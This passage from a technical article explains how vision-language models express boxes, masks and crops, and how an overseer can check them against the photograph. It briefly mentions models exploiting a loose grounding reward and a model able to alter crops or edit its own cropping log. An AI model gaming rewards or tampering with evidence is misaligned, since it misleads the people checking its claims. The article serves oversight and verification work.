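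Tightness matters because a box around the whole photograph would contain the mug even if the model had not located it. Such a box would pass a check that only tests whether the mug is inside, although its IoU with the true box is just 0.015. Models can learn to exploit such a loose test. One of the rewards that Yu and colleagues used to train GroundAnything lets a single box count toward several objects, so they combined it with a stricter reward that penalizes oversized and duplicate boxes.

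As with a point, a box counts as a claim that its target exists only if the model could have declined to draw one. LocateAnything and GroundAnything can both explicitly answer that a requested object is absent. *Point-It-Out*, by contrast, tells Qwen models that the object always exists and that they should output one box. Under those instructions, a model asked for a blue mug that isn't there might box the kettle as its best guess.

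A box also supports claims about size and shape that a point can't. From the mug's box in pixels, a text-only judge can work out that the mug is 100 pixels wide and 120 high, so it looks taller than it is wide. Normalized coordinates can mislead the judge, because they stretch heights relative to widths in a photograph that is wider than it is high. A bowl 110 pixels wide and 100 high would come out as 110 by 125, and would seem taller than it is wide. The judge can undo the distortion if it has the image's dimensions. Neither pixel nor normalized coordinates give the mug's real size, which also depends on its distance from the camera.

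For a checker, the most practical advantage is that a box, unlike a point, defines exactly which patch to cut out.

### What else is in the box

That patch nearly always contains more than the object. If the red mug fills 80% of its box, the other 2,400 pixels show the counter or whatever is behind the mug. A box around a thin diagonal cable would be almost all background.

A box can match the true box well even though its center misses the object. *PinGround* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on boxes that matched the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The center missed the object for 14.1% of boxes in a set of everyday photographs, and for 24.4% in a set where the model had to find an object from a description. In the everyday photographs, the centers missed 56% of dining tables but only 12% of people. Taking the centers of good boxes would therefore produce many bad points.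 If the overseer wants a point as well, it is better to ask the model for one.

Neighboring objects are a bigger problem than plain background, because a checker can mistake them for the target. A box around the second mug, which is half behind the kettle, may include part of the kettle. If the kettle is silver and the model wrongly describes the mug as silver, a checker who asks only whether the box contains something silver will confirm a false claim. The question has to name the object as well as the color.

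A box can also fall between two objects. Wang and colleagues found that when similar objects stand in rows, a model that predicts all four coordinates at once can place an edge partway between two of them. LocateAnything's default mode treats a coordinate as doubtful if its most likely value has a probability below 0.7 and its five most likely values spread over more than 80 steps of the scale. The software then discards the box and has the model write the coordinates one at a time. If two identical mugs stood side by side, an uncorrected box might contain the right half of one and the left half of the other. A recognizer that only had to decide whether the box contained a mug would probably accept it.

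## How do models produce segmentation masks, and how can a mask be checked?

A mask can show that a box straddles two mugs, because the marked pixels would form two separate pieces, one at each side of the box. But a model that answers in text has no obvious way to write the 800,000 labels that a mask of the kitchen photograph needs. Some models use a second network to produce the mask. Others write a compressed mask as text, or derive one from the scores they compute for each part of the image.

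### A token that stands for a mask

*Reasoning segmentation* means masking something that a request describes only indirectly, such as "the thing you would drink coffee from". The survey *Reasoning Segmentation for Images and Videos* (2025) credits LISA, a 2023 model, with the first attempt.

LISA's designers added one special token to a language model's vocabulary. As *Reasoning to Attend* (2024) explains, LISA includes this token in its answer if the requested object exists. Software takes the token's internal representation, h, from the last layer of the language model and passes it through a small network, φ. A mask decoder, D, combines the result with features of the image, f, to produce the mask:

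$$\hat{M}=D\big(f,\varphi(h)\big)$$

The decoder comes from Segment Anything (SAM), Meta's series of models that turn a prompt, such as a point, into a mask.

The overseer receives a sentence and, separately, an array the size of the image. A text-only judge gets only the sentence and can't tell from it where the mug is. Nobody can read h, a long list of numbers, so if the mask covers the kettle, it is hard to tell whether the language model chose the wrong object or the decoder made the wrong mask from the right choice. *AnchorSeg* (2026) makes the related criticism that a single token has to encode both what to segment and where it is, and loses the structure of the reasoning behind it. The paper proposes giving the decoder several reasoning tokens and a separate anchor token instead.

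LISA used one token for each category of object, so a request for two mugs would produce a single mask covering both. The survey describes a successor, LISA++, that masks each object separately. It also describes models that can output a rejection token instead of always producing a mask.

### Masks written as text

In *Text4Seg++*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2025) produce masks without the decoder. Their earlier model, Text4Seg, divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and writes a label for each cell. In the kitchen photograph, each cell is 62.5 by 50 pixels, and the red mug touches six cells. For a row through the middle of the mug, the model would write "others" six times, "red mug" twice and "others" eight times.

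Writing every label took an average of 583 tokens on one standard test, and about 19 seconds on an older graphics processor. Lan and colleagues therefore had the model write each run of identical labels once, with a count. This cut the average to 154 tokens and made the model about three times faster, with no loss of accuracy. They ended runs at the end of each row, because letting them continue into the next row lowered the overlap score by nearly 4 points.

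A text-only judge can read this kind of mask directly. A program can also check that the counts in each row add up to 16, which would catch a missing or extra label. But the cells are too coarse to show the mug's handle.

Text4Seg++ first writes a bounding box, then uses special tokens to mark each cell in a 64 by 64 grid inside it as foreground or background. For the red mug, each cell is about 1.6 by 1.9 pixels. The grid covers only the box, so if the box cuts off the handle, the mask will too.

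Models can also write the coordinates of the corners of a polygon around the object. Lan and colleagues report that models that do this often perform worse, because language models struggle to relate a sequence of coordinates to an exact shape. But Google's Gemini models have since adopted this approach.

### What Gemini models return

Google introduced masks inside bounding boxes with Gemini 2.5. Google's *Conversational image segmentation with Gemini 2.5* recommends turning off thinking in 2.5 Flash and asking it for a list with a box, a mask and a label for each object. According to a developer's post on Google's forum, *Image Understanding and Segmentation Mask Support*, the documentation said each mask would be an image file encoded as text. Each pixel would have a value from 0 to 255 representing a probability, so the overseer would have to choose a cutoff to get a yes-or-no mask. Instead,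 the developer got a string of special mask tokens from Gemini 2.5, which can't be interpreted without the right decoder, and a polygon from Gemini 3.5.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether Gemini 3 and later models can segment images. The *Gemini 3 developer guide* says that Gemini 3 Pro and 3 Flash don't support pixel-level masks, and recommends Gemini 2.5 Flash for them. A migration guide that covers Gemini 4 lists segmentation as unsupported by Gemini 3 Pro and all later models. But *Image understanding*, which includes examples for Gemini 3.8 Flash, still lists masks as available, now as polygons. The most likely explanation is that the other two guides mean only pixel masks.

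Gemini 2.5 is no longer much of an alternative. Google limited the 2.5 models to existing users on September 18, 2026. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for 2.5 Flash have gone to 3.5 Flash-Lite since December 1. An overseer should therefore expect polygons from current Gemini models and test Gemini 4 before relying on it for masks.

The axes are easy to confuse because, within the same answer, the box puts y first and the polygon puts x first. The red mug's box is 375, 400, 525, 500, but a polygon corner at the top left of that box would be 400, 375. Google's description is also somewhat unclear about whether the polygon's coordinates run from 0 to 1000 across the whole image or just across the box. Comparing the polygon's range with the box should settle this. If the polygon for a small mug stretches from near 0 to near 1000 in both directions, its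 coordinates are probably relative to the box.

A polygon with few corners cuts off curves. If a model places n corners evenly around the rim of a round plate, the polygon's IoU with the plate is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{n}{2\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

A polygon with six corners, as in the example the developer posted, has an IoU of only 0.83, even though every corner is in exactly the right place. With 20 corners, the IoU is 0.98. A single polygon also can't leave out the gap between the mug and its handle without an awkward cut. Nor can it mark both visible parts of a cable that runs behind the kettle.

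### Scores for every patch

Tencent's *Youtu-VL* (2026) can write polygons of up to 20 points. It can also produce a mask without writing coordinates or using a separate decoder. Like other language models, it chooses its next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. It also learns to score the vocabulary at each image token, which covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, according to what that patch shows.

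To segment the kitchen, the model first names the categories it finds, such as "mug", "kettle" and "counter". A category's name may consist of several tokens. For each category k, software averages the scores Z at image token v over the set of tokens in its name, S<sub>k</sub>:

$$\hat{Z}_{v,k}=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{t\in S_k}Z_{v,t}$$

The software arranges these averages in a grid, enlarges it to the image's size by interpolation, and gives each pixel the category with the highest value. It then adds the resulting mask to the conversation as a string, so the overseer receives text that a program can turn back into a mask.

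The red mug is only about three image tokens wide and four high, so much of the mask's outline is interpolated. Zooming in gives the model finer detail, and an optional clean-up step uses the colors of neighboring pixels to sharpen the edges. The method gives both mugs a single mask because they share the category "mug". It also assigns each pixel to the best of the listed categories, so if the model fails to list a tomato, the tomato's pixels go to another category, perhaps "mug".

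### A claim about every pixel

A mask can be wrong in many more ways than a box can. It can omit the mug's handle, extend onto the counter, merge the mug with the kettle or mark stray pixels on the far wall.

Many of these errors would not show in a box. The second mug's box may include part of the kettle whether or not the model has confused the two objects. The mug's mask should not include any of the kettle, so if it covers the kettle's spout, a checker can see where the mask is wrong.

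A mask also makes some claims easier to test with simple software. To test the claim that the mug is red, a program can count the red pixels in the mug's mask. If the claim is true, nearly all 9,600 pixels should be red, apart from highlights and shadows. A fifth of the pixels in the mug's box show the background, so the same count there would be harder to interpret.

However, the model that made the claim may not have specified all this detail. If it outputs only a point and SAM turns that point into a mask, the outline comes from SAM.

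### Looking at the mask

The most direct check is to draw the mask's outline over the image. A person or a second model can then see what lies on both sides of the line, including any part of the object the mask misses. A thin outline is better than a colored fill, because a translucent red fill would make a white mug look pink. The outline also needs to contrast with the object, since a red line would be hard to see against a red mug.

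A tool can instead turn everything outside the mask gray. This removes the kettle and the counter, so a recognizer can't infer "mug" from the surroundings. But the shape of the mask can also suggest the answer. If a model drew a mug-shaped mask over bare counter, a recognizer that relies too much on shape might label the region a mug.

The reverse view helps find parts of the object that the mask missed. If the tool grays out the masked pixels and shows only a narrow strip around them, a missed handle will stand out. A wider view could confuse the checker, because the second mug would still be visible.

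Some checks don't require the image. A program can find the smallest box that contains the mask and compare it with the box the model gave. This comparison is very sensitive to stray pixels. If the mask for the red mug includes one extra pixel near the top right of the photograph, at (900, 100), the smallest box around the mask becomes more than 13 times as large as the mug's box. The IoU of the two boxes falls to 0.07, while the mask's own IoU hardly changes.

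The program can also calculate the fill ratio, the share of the box that the mask covers. It should be about 0.8 for the red mug. A ratio of exactly 1 would suggest that the model had just returned its box in another format.

Agreement between a mask and its box is weaker evidence if one was derived from the other. A Text4Seg++ mask can't extend beyond its box, so finding the mask inside the box shows nothing about the model's accuracy. Even when the two are produced independently, they can agree on the wrong object. If both mark a kettle and the claim is about something else, the mask will still fit the box.

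### Measuring the outline separately

IoU compares areas, so a large object can score well despite a poor outline, and a small error on a thin object can lower the score sharply. In the table, three objects in the kitchen are treated as solid rectangles, and each mask's outline is 2 pixels too far in on every side.

| Object | Size in pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | 800 by 400 | 0.99 |
| Red mug | 100 by 120 | 0.93 |
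| Cable | 500 by 6 | 0.33 |

The outline is equally close to the true edge in all three cases. A boundary score reflects this by comparing the two outlines instead of the areas inside them. One common version uses a tolerance of t pixels:

$$P_b=\frac{\text{predicted outline within }t\text{ of the true outline}}{\text{whole predicted outline}}$$

$$R_b=\frac{\text{true outline within }t\text{ of the predicted outline}}{\text{whole true outline}}$$

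The boundary score is the harmonic mean of the two, like F1. With a tolerance of 3 pixels, all three masks in the table would score close to 1.

A boundary score can also reveal a missing part. If the handle makes up 900 of the mug's 9,600 pixels, a mask without it still has an IoU of 0.91, which would count as excellent on most benchmarks. But much of the handle's outline is far from any predicted outline, so R<sub>b</sub> drops. The omission matters if the claim is that the handle is chipped.

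Some benchmarks average the area and boundary scores. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) includes such averages in its video results for Meta's segmentation model. An overseer interested in edges would need the two scores separately.

Without a true mask, an overseer can't calculate either score. As a rough substitute, the overseer can compare colors just inside and just outside the outline. A stretch with red on both sides may mean the mask has cut through the mug. This test is far from conclusive, because a shadow can create a strong edge where no object ends, and a red mug in front of a red towel may have almost no visible edge. The overseer can also get a mask from an unrelated segmentation model and look closely wherever the outlines differ.

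### How SAM 3's developers check masks

SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase, such as "red mug", and masks every instance in an image. To build its training data, Carion and colleagues had one model propose phrases for each image and another propose masks. An annotator then accepted or rejected each mask based on its quality and relevance to the phrase. A separate step checked whether any instances were missing. If the masks for a phrase failed that check, people corrected them by hand.

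At first people did all the checking, which produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. Carion and colleagues then used these human decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a vision-language model from Meta, to check masks. This verifier receives the image, the phrase and the mask, and chooses a rating from a fixed list. Together with a similar verifier that checks for missing instances, it roughly doubled the speed of annotation and let people work on the hardest cases.

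Carion and colleagues describe the verifiers' accuracy as near-human, and elsewhere say that their AI annotators match or surpass people. The mask verifier worked well on new kinds of images without further training, while the verifier for missing instances needed some extra human labels. This difference makes sense, since checking for missing instances requires searching the whole image rather than looking at one place.

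Carion and colleagues also tested whether the verifiers could improve SAM 3's output. Their main score multiplies an F1 for masks on images that contain the object by a measure of how well the model detects whether the object is present. The second measure ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance.

| Who or what produced the masks | Main score | F1 for masks | Presence score |
|---|---|---|---|
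| SAM 3 alone | 54.0 | 65.9 | 0.82 |
| SAM 3, with presence scored by the verifier for missing instances | 61.2 | 70.8 | 0.86 |
| The same, with rejected masks discarded | 62.3 | 71.1 | 0.87 |
| People | 72.8 | 77.0 | 0.94 |

Discarding the masks that the mask verifier rejected added only 1.1 points, but this doesn't show that the verifier is inaccurate. The other verifier had already raised the score by 7.2 points, perhaps by removing some of the same mistakes. Discarding a bad mask also doesn't replace it with a good one, so it can improve precision but not recall. An overseer needs to avoid accepting false claims more than to find every object, so a verifier that only rejects masks could be more useful for oversight than the 1.1-point gain suggests.

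An overseer would do better to ask about a mask's quality and relevance separately, because the annotators judged both at once. A rough mask of the red mug still supports the claim that there is a red mug, but a perfect mask of a tomato doesn't.

A general vision-language model can also inspect masks. In the SAM 3 Agent, such a model turns a complicated request into simple phrases, inspects the masks that SAM 3 returns, and tries again until it finds them satisfactory. On a test of reasoning segmentation, this system had an average IoU of 0.63 with a small Qwen2.5-VL model and 0.74 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The segmentation model was the same, so the improvement came from better phrases, better inspection or both. But a model that inspects masks for its own answer isn't an independent checker, so an overseer should use a different model to check them.

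### Neat masks of the wrong thing

A neat outline is poor evidence that a claim is true. Carion and colleagues trained versions of SAM 3 with different numbers of hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are not in an image but that the model is likely to mask anyway. On images that contained the object, the version trained with no hard negatives masked it about as well as the version trained with 30 per image (F1 of 62.4 and 62.8). But it was much worse at recognizing when there was nothing to mask, with a presence score of 0.44 compared with 0.68.

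A neat outline might still persuade a reviewer that the label is right, because a careful hand tracing shows that a person looked closely at the object. But a mask decoder can trace a kettle just as neatly when the label is "mug". A precise outline could also make the mistake easier to notice, because a line that follows the kettle's spout and lid is harder to take for a mug than a loose box containing both the kettle and a mug.

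A user study could measure these effects by showing people the same true and false claims with a neat mask, a rough mask, a box or no mark. Neat masks would be useful evidence if they led people to accept more true claims and fewer false ones. If people accepted more of both, the masks would be making claims more convincing without helping people judge them. Until then, a reviewer who names the object before seeing the claim should work from a crop without the outline.

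## Can a segmentation model turn a point or box into a region worth checking?

If a vision-language model can't write masks but can point to the red mug, the overseer's tool can pass that point to a promptable segmentation model, which returns a mask. The tool then doesn't have to guess how much of the photograph around the point to cut out. But the segmentation model, called the converter here, will outline something wherever the point lands. The mask's value as evidence depends on how the converter works and what input it received.

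### One image, many prompts

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes the first model in Meta's SAM series. The model's large image encoder turns a photograph into a grid of features, and a prompt encoder turns each point or box into numbers that represent its position and type. A small mask decoder combines the two and estimates the probability that each location belongs to the object. Because the image encoder doesn't use the prompt, it runs only once per photograph. After that, each new prompt took about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so a tool can quickly try many points on the same image.

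One point can lie on both a part and a whole, such as a flower painted on a mug and the mug itself. A model with one output would average the possible masks and match none of them well. SAM returns three masks, which are usually enough to cover a small part, a larger part and the whole. In training, only the mask with the lowest error counts toward the loss, so the other two can differ from it without a penalty. SAM also estimates each mask's IoU with the object, and software normally keeps the mask with the highest estimate.

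A score of 0.95 for a mask of the mug is a prediction that the outline fits the object well. It is not a 95% chance that the object is a mug, because the converter received a point and not the word "mug".

The first SAM was weak at ranking its three masks. With one point per object, its top-ranked mask beat an earlier system's on 16 of 23 datasets. When the researchers used the true mask to pick the best of the three, SAM beat the earlier system on all 23. An overseer doesn't have the true mask. A tool could show all three masks to a recognizer instead, but that gives a false claim three chances to pass.

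SAM 2 extended the method to video, and SAM 3 added text prompts. SAM 3 still proposes three masks for a click and keeps the one with the highest confidence score. It can also treat a box as an example of what to look for and return every similar object in the image. A tool that used this mode by mistake could send in the red mug's box and get back both mugs. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), a March 2026 update mainly makes the model faster on video.

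### One click is often too few

Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on SA-37, a collection of 37 datasets for segmentation by clicking. The table gives the average IoU.

| Model | One click | Three clicks | Five clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 1 | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.821 |
| SAM 2.1 | 0.664 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| SAM 3 | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.851 |

With one click, SAM 3 is no better than its predecessor, and with more clicks it is only slightly better. The number of clicks matters far more than the version, so even SAM 1 with three clicks easily beats SAM 3 with one.

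Much of the gain from extra points comes from clarifying which object the user meant. When Mintun and colleagues tested SAM 1 on photographs of people, its average IoU was about 0.55 with one random point and 0.90 with three. A point on a shirt could indicate the shirt or the person wearing it, and a perfect mask of the shirt scores badly if the reference mask covers the whole person. A low score with one point therefore doesn't always mean the outline is poor. In a separate study, human raters typically gave SAM's one-point masks 7 to 9 out of 10.

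Tests like SA-37 simulate a user who knows the correct region. The first click goes near the middle of that region, and later clicks correct mistakes in the mask. A vision-language model that points at a mug once, perhaps near its rim, gives the segmentation model less information. Asking for three points on the same mug should help if the vision-language model has found the mug.

### A box is a better prompt

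A box removes most of the ambiguity, because the painted flower is too small to fill the mug's box and the group of things on the counter is too big to fit in it. *More than Segmentation* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared point and box prompts on robotic surgery images from two datasets, released in 2017 and 2018. The table shows how well the masks separated instruments from background, again measured by average IoU.

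| Model | Point, 2017 set | Box, 2017 set | Point, 2018 set | Box, 2018 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 1 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| SAM 2 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| SAM 3 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Even SAM 1 with a box did better than SAM 3 with a point. Boxes weren't reliably better on video. When SAM 3 received a prompt only on the first frame and had to track the instrument from there, a point did better than a box on the 2017 set (0.82 against 0.61) but worse on the 2018 set.

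These are also best cases, because the researchers fitted every box exactly to the true mask. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) tested boxes drawn by ordinary users. They showed 2,500 people a photograph, then the target region alone for three seconds, then the photograph again, and asked them to draw a box from memory. Fifty people drew a box for each of 500 images. Similar boxes often produced dissimilar masks. For the largest SAM 2.1 model on one set of everyday photographs, the average IoU was 0.85, with a standard deviation between users of 0.13. In some images, moving the box by one pixel changed the mask substantially.

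They didn't report results for SAM 3, and a model's boxes may go wrong in different ways from a person's. Still, an overseer who plans to rely on the outline should test it. The tool can move each edge of the box by a few pixels, run the decoder again and compare the masks. If the mug's handle appears in some masks but not others, the mask can't support a claim about the handle. If the masks barely change, the outline is at least stable.

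### A box and a list of yes-or-no answers

The prompt can also include more of the vision-language model's predictions about the object. In *CoT Referring*, Dong, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) trained a model called RefLM to write a box followed by yes-or-no labels, each indicating whether a particular point inside the box lies on the target. The points are evenly spaced, so the model doesn't need to write their coordinates. The SAM decoder then turns the box and the labeled points into a mask.

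For the red mug, RefLM might write 400, 375, 500, 525, then "Yes" for most points and "No" for those near the corners and in the gap behind the handle. With 15 points, the prompt takes only 19 tokens.

The labels help an overseer because people can read them, unlike the numbers that LISA passes to its decoder. A box around the kettle means the language model picked the wrong object. If the box and labels are right but the mask still extends onto the counter, SAM made the error. A checker can also test each label separately, and can refute a "No" as easily as a "Yes".

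More points didn't always give a better mask. On one test, the average IoU was 0.757 with 5 points, 0.784 with 15 and 0.772 with 25. *BALD-SAM* (2026) reports a larger drop. From one central point, SAM 3 had an IoU of 0.718, compared with 0.684 for SAM 2 and 0.534 for SAM 1. Adding points with a selection method tuned on SAM 1 raised SAM 1's IoU to 0.621 but lowered SAM 3's to 0.427. An overseer who upgrades the segmentation model therefore needs to retest the prompting method.

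Points left out of the prompt would also be useful for checking the mask. Suppose RefLM labels all 25 points in a five-by-five grid, and the tool gives SAM only 15 of them. The other ten can test the mask because SAM never received their labels. The points labeled "No" are the most informative, since a mask that filled the whole box would match every "Yes".

RefLM also marks the objects it uses to locate its target. When asked for the cat on the chair, it first boxes the chair and then the cat. On a test of descriptions that involve at least three related objects, training in this order raised the average IoU of its masks from 0.598 to 0.626. The extra boxes may be more useful to an overseer than that 2.8-point gain. If a claim is about the mug behind the kettle, a checker can first confirm that the model boxed the right kettle. If it didn't, that explains why it also got the mug wrong.

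### A language model that searches for its own mask

The SAM 3 Agent, described above, sends SAM 3 phrases instead of coordinates. Carion and colleagues give its vision-language model four tools. The first sends SAM 3 a phrase and draws the resulting masks on the image, each with a number. The second shows the masks one at a time, in case they are small or overlap. The third returns the chosen masks as the final answer, and the fourth reports that nothing in the image fits.

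In one example, a user asked for "the stronger Mario" on a banner with pixel-art figures. SAM 3 found nothing for "stronger Mario" or "Mario". When the agent tried "pixel character", SAM 3 returned four masks, and the agent's vision-language model chose the second as the one that fit the request.

On ReasonSeg, the reasoning segmentation test, the agent's average IoU was 0.702 with Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.737 with the much larger Qwen3-VL 235B, nearly as high as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best version of LISA scored 0.613, even though it was trained on the benchmark's own examples and the agent was not. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.306 when it wrote the masks itself. All these models are now old, and a stronger one would probably choose better phrases and masks.

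The agent can still select the wrong object at the last step. When asked for a black object that protects from rain, held by a person in jeans, it correctly searched for "black umbrella" but selected the wrong umbrella. SAM 3's outline had no bearing on that mistake.

A long search is a problem for an overseer because the agent stops when it accepts a mask, and more attempts give it more chances to accept a bad one. On hard requests it took as many as 60 steps. If it wrongly accepted a bad mask 2% of the time and attempts were independent, which real ones are not, it would have a 33% chance of accepting a mask within 20 attempts at finding something that isn't there. The final mask alone doesn't show whether it came from the first phrase or the twentieth. The agent also removes earlier attempts from its context to save space, keeping only a list of the phrases, so the overseer's tool should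 save the complete record separately.

### A clean outline of the wrong thing

SAM outlines wrong targets neatly because Mintun and colleagues designed it to return a "valid" mask for any prompt, meaning a reasonable mask of at least one object that the prompt could refer to. This is ideal for someone clicking on a photograph, because they know what they meant to click. But it makes a wrong point harder for an overseer to notice, because that point can also get a clean mask and a high score.

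Converting a point to a mask can still expose some wrong points. If the model's point misses the mug and lands on the counter, the mask may cover 40% of the photograph. A text-only judge given the mask's size can tell that it is implausibly large for a mug. The judge can also compare the mask with a claim about shape, or notice that two points supposedly on different mugs produced the same mask. A point on a tomato about the size of the mug would pass all these tests, so a recognizer still has to name what is inside the outline.

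### When the model and the converter agree

Suppose the model draws a box around the red mug, a converter produces a mask, and the smallest box around that mask nearly matches the model's box. What this match shows depends on the converter's input.

If a segmentation model such as SAM was given the box being checked, a mask that fits the box is weak evidence that the box is right, because the mask was derived from it. A mismatch is more useful. If the box is twice as wide as the mug and equally tall, SAM may outline only the mug. A tight box around that mask would have an IoU of 0.5 with the original box, which would show that the original is too loose.

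A better test gives SAM only the model's point, then checks whether the resulting mask reaches the edges of the model's box. Invented coordinates, a loose box, or a box that straddles two mugs would rarely pass. But a point and box that both mark the wrong object can still pass.

Suppose that 80% of a model's boxes fit the right object, 8% fit a different object and 12% fit nothing well. These figures are made up, but the share of errors that are on another object, 40%, is within the range that Cui and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the check passes 90% of boxes that fit any object and 10% of the others. Among the boxes that pass, 90% are on the right object, so the overseer can be somewhat more confident in them. But because the check passes boxes on the wrong object as often as boxes on the right one, the share on a different object rises slightly, from 8% to 9%, and these boxes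 account for six out of seven of the remaining errors.

The check can also reject a true claim. If the model's point is on the painted flower, SAM may outline only the flower, which won't match a correct box around the mug. A tool could compare the box with all three candidate masks and keep the best match, but bad boxes would also pass more often.

To check the object's name as well as its location, the overseer can give SAM 3 only the phrase "red mug" and see whether any of its masks matches the model's box. If one does, a second system has connected those words with that part of the photograph. The overseer could also try rival phrases, such as "tomato" or "red bowl". If one of them produces the same mask, the match for "red mug" is much weaker evidence.

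This works only for things that SAM 3 can find by name. In the surgical images, prompting with instrument names gave an average IoU of 0.20 on the 2017 set and 0.48 on the 2018 set, compared with 0.93 for boxes on both. A mismatch there is weak evidence about whether the model's box is correct. Meta also warns that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialist terms such as "platelet" and doesn't support long descriptions such as "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf".

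### Two witnesses with the same training

Even with separate prompts, two systems can make the same mistake. Suppose that the model and the converter each put "red mug" on a wrong object with probability e. When the model is wrong, the converter makes the same mistake with probability c. If two wrong answers always land on the same object, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{ec}{1-2e+2ec}$$

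If each system has an error rate e of 10% and their errors are independent, the chance c that one is wrong when the other is wrong is also 10%, and about 1 agreed answer in 82 is wrong. If c is 50%, 1 in 18 is wrong, so their agreement is much weaker evidence even though each system is as accurate as before.

Shared training data can raise c, and the SAM models share a lot of it. SAM 1 produced the masks in SA-1B, a dataset of 1.1 billion masks that later helped train SAM 3. SAM 2 proposed the first masks for SAM 3's new training data, and people corrected masks with a tool built on SAM 1. People and other models checked much of this data, so SAM 3 won't necessarily repeat every earlier mistake. But a match between SAM 2 and SAM 3 is still weaker evidence than a match between two independent models.

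Vision-language models also share training data. Carion and colleagues note that nearly all of them have trained on boxes from RefCOCO, a family of datasets in which people describe one object in a photograph. They traced most of the SAM 3 Agent's low scores on these datasets to errors or quirks in the reference masks. Two models that learned the same quirks could agree on a box that a careful person would reject. Qwen2.5-VL drew the boxes for the reasoning steps in RefLM's data and GPT-4o approved them, so neither would be a fully independent checker of RefLM.

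Some shared mistakes do little harm. If both systems always leave the handle out of a mug's mask, they agree on a slightly wrong outline but are still right that there is a mug. If both mistake red tomatoes for mugs, however, their agreement supports a false claim. An overseer can estimate c, which can't be calculated from the systems' separate accuracy scores, by running both on images with known answers, including plenty of tomatoes, and counting how often the converter repeats the model's mistakes.

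## What does a returned crop show, and what does it leave out?

Of the four formats, only a crop lets someone without the kitchen photograph see part of it. If the crop shows a red mug, they can recognize it themselves instead of relying on a second model to identify it. They still have to trust that the pixels came from this kitchen, and how much they have to trust depends on who cut the crop.

### Who cuts the crop

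The safest arrangement is for the model to give only coordinates and for a tool the overseer controls to cut the crop from the stored photograph. The model then selects which part of the photograph the overseer sees but can't alter it. If the crop shows a red mug, there is a red mug in the stored photograph. If it shows bare counter, either the model gave the wrong coordinates or the tool applied them incorrectly.

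*Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a cropping tool for Qwen3-VL models that an overseer could run in this way. The model specifies an image and a box, and the tool converts the box from a 0–1000 scale to pixels, cuts out the region and returns it. The model can also crop an earlier crop, using coordinates relative to that crop. If it first crops the square from (300, 200) to (700, 600), then crops the result from (250, 250) to (500, 550), it gets exactly the red mug's box. Someone who applied the second set of coordinates to the whole photograph would get a region with 6.25 times the area. An overseer therefore needs the full list of calls to know where a crop came from.

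If the model runs its own cropping tool, the crop is only as trustworthy as that tool and its log. A model that can write image-processing code could also sharpen the crop, change its colors or paste something in. The overseer can conclude from the crop that the photograph contains a red mug only if the log shows that the model did nothing but crop the image, and the model couldn't have edited the log.

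A model might also return a crop that nobody has matched to the photograph. This shows only that a picture of a red mug exists, since the crop could come from a picture of another kitchen or from an image generator. The overseer can follow it up, but it isn't evidence about this photograph until someone matches it.

### Tying a crop to its source

When the overseer's tool has the photograph and the coordinates, it can cut the crop again and compare the pixels. *ZK-IMG* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about image edits in general, that a verifier can replay them if the owner can release the original. For the red mug this means comparing 12,000 pixels, which takes very little computation. The match will be exact only if nobody has resized or recompressed the crop. Before the model receives the photograph, the overseer should also record its cryptographic hash, a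 short code that changes if the file changes at all. Otherwise someone could later swap the photograph undetected.

If a crop comes without coordinates, the tool can compare it with the photograph at every possible position. A crop of 100 by 120 pixels fits in the kitchen photograph in 613,581 positions, which a computer can search quickly. A crop of the mug should match in one place, but a crop of a plain white wall might match in many, and then the tool couldn't tell which part of the wall it came from.

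A crop is harder to trace when nobody knows which photograph it came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that maintains a standard for recording where images come from, describes two ways to search. Software can read an invisible watermark that holds an identifier, or it can compute a perceptual fingerprint, which changes little when someone resizes an image, and look for similar fingerprints in a database. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches because they are approximate. A small crop will probably be harder to trace than a resized photograph, since it may hold too little of the watermark and its fingerprint may differ greatly from that of the whole photograph.

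Someone could also copy a watermark onto an unrelated image, so C2PA suggests comparing fingerprints after finding a record by its watermark. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes a way to prove how close two fingerprints are while keeping one of them secret. The proofs take seconds to make and milliseconds to check.

The C2PA standard lets cameras and editing programs attach signed records to images. If a newspaper crops a photograph from a compatible camera, the editing program's record lists the original as the parent and the crop as an edit. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a record can also mark regions that AI has changed, so an overseer could check whether a crop overlaps one.

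However, the program signs its own account of what it did. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that the standard covers whether a record belongs to the image, is correctly formed and is free from tampering, not whether the history it gives is good. An editing program with a valid signing key could paste a mug into the image and record only a crop. A flaw also allowed people to obtain fraudulent signatures from a Nikon camera, and Nikon revoked all its C2PA certificates as a result, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

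### Signatures that survive cropping

An ordinary signature on a photograph becomes invalid when someone crops it. Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025), in *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, designed one that doesn't. The camera divides the photograph into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and signs each block x together with its row i and column j:

$$S_{ij}=k\cdot H(i\,|\,j\,|\,x_{ij})$$

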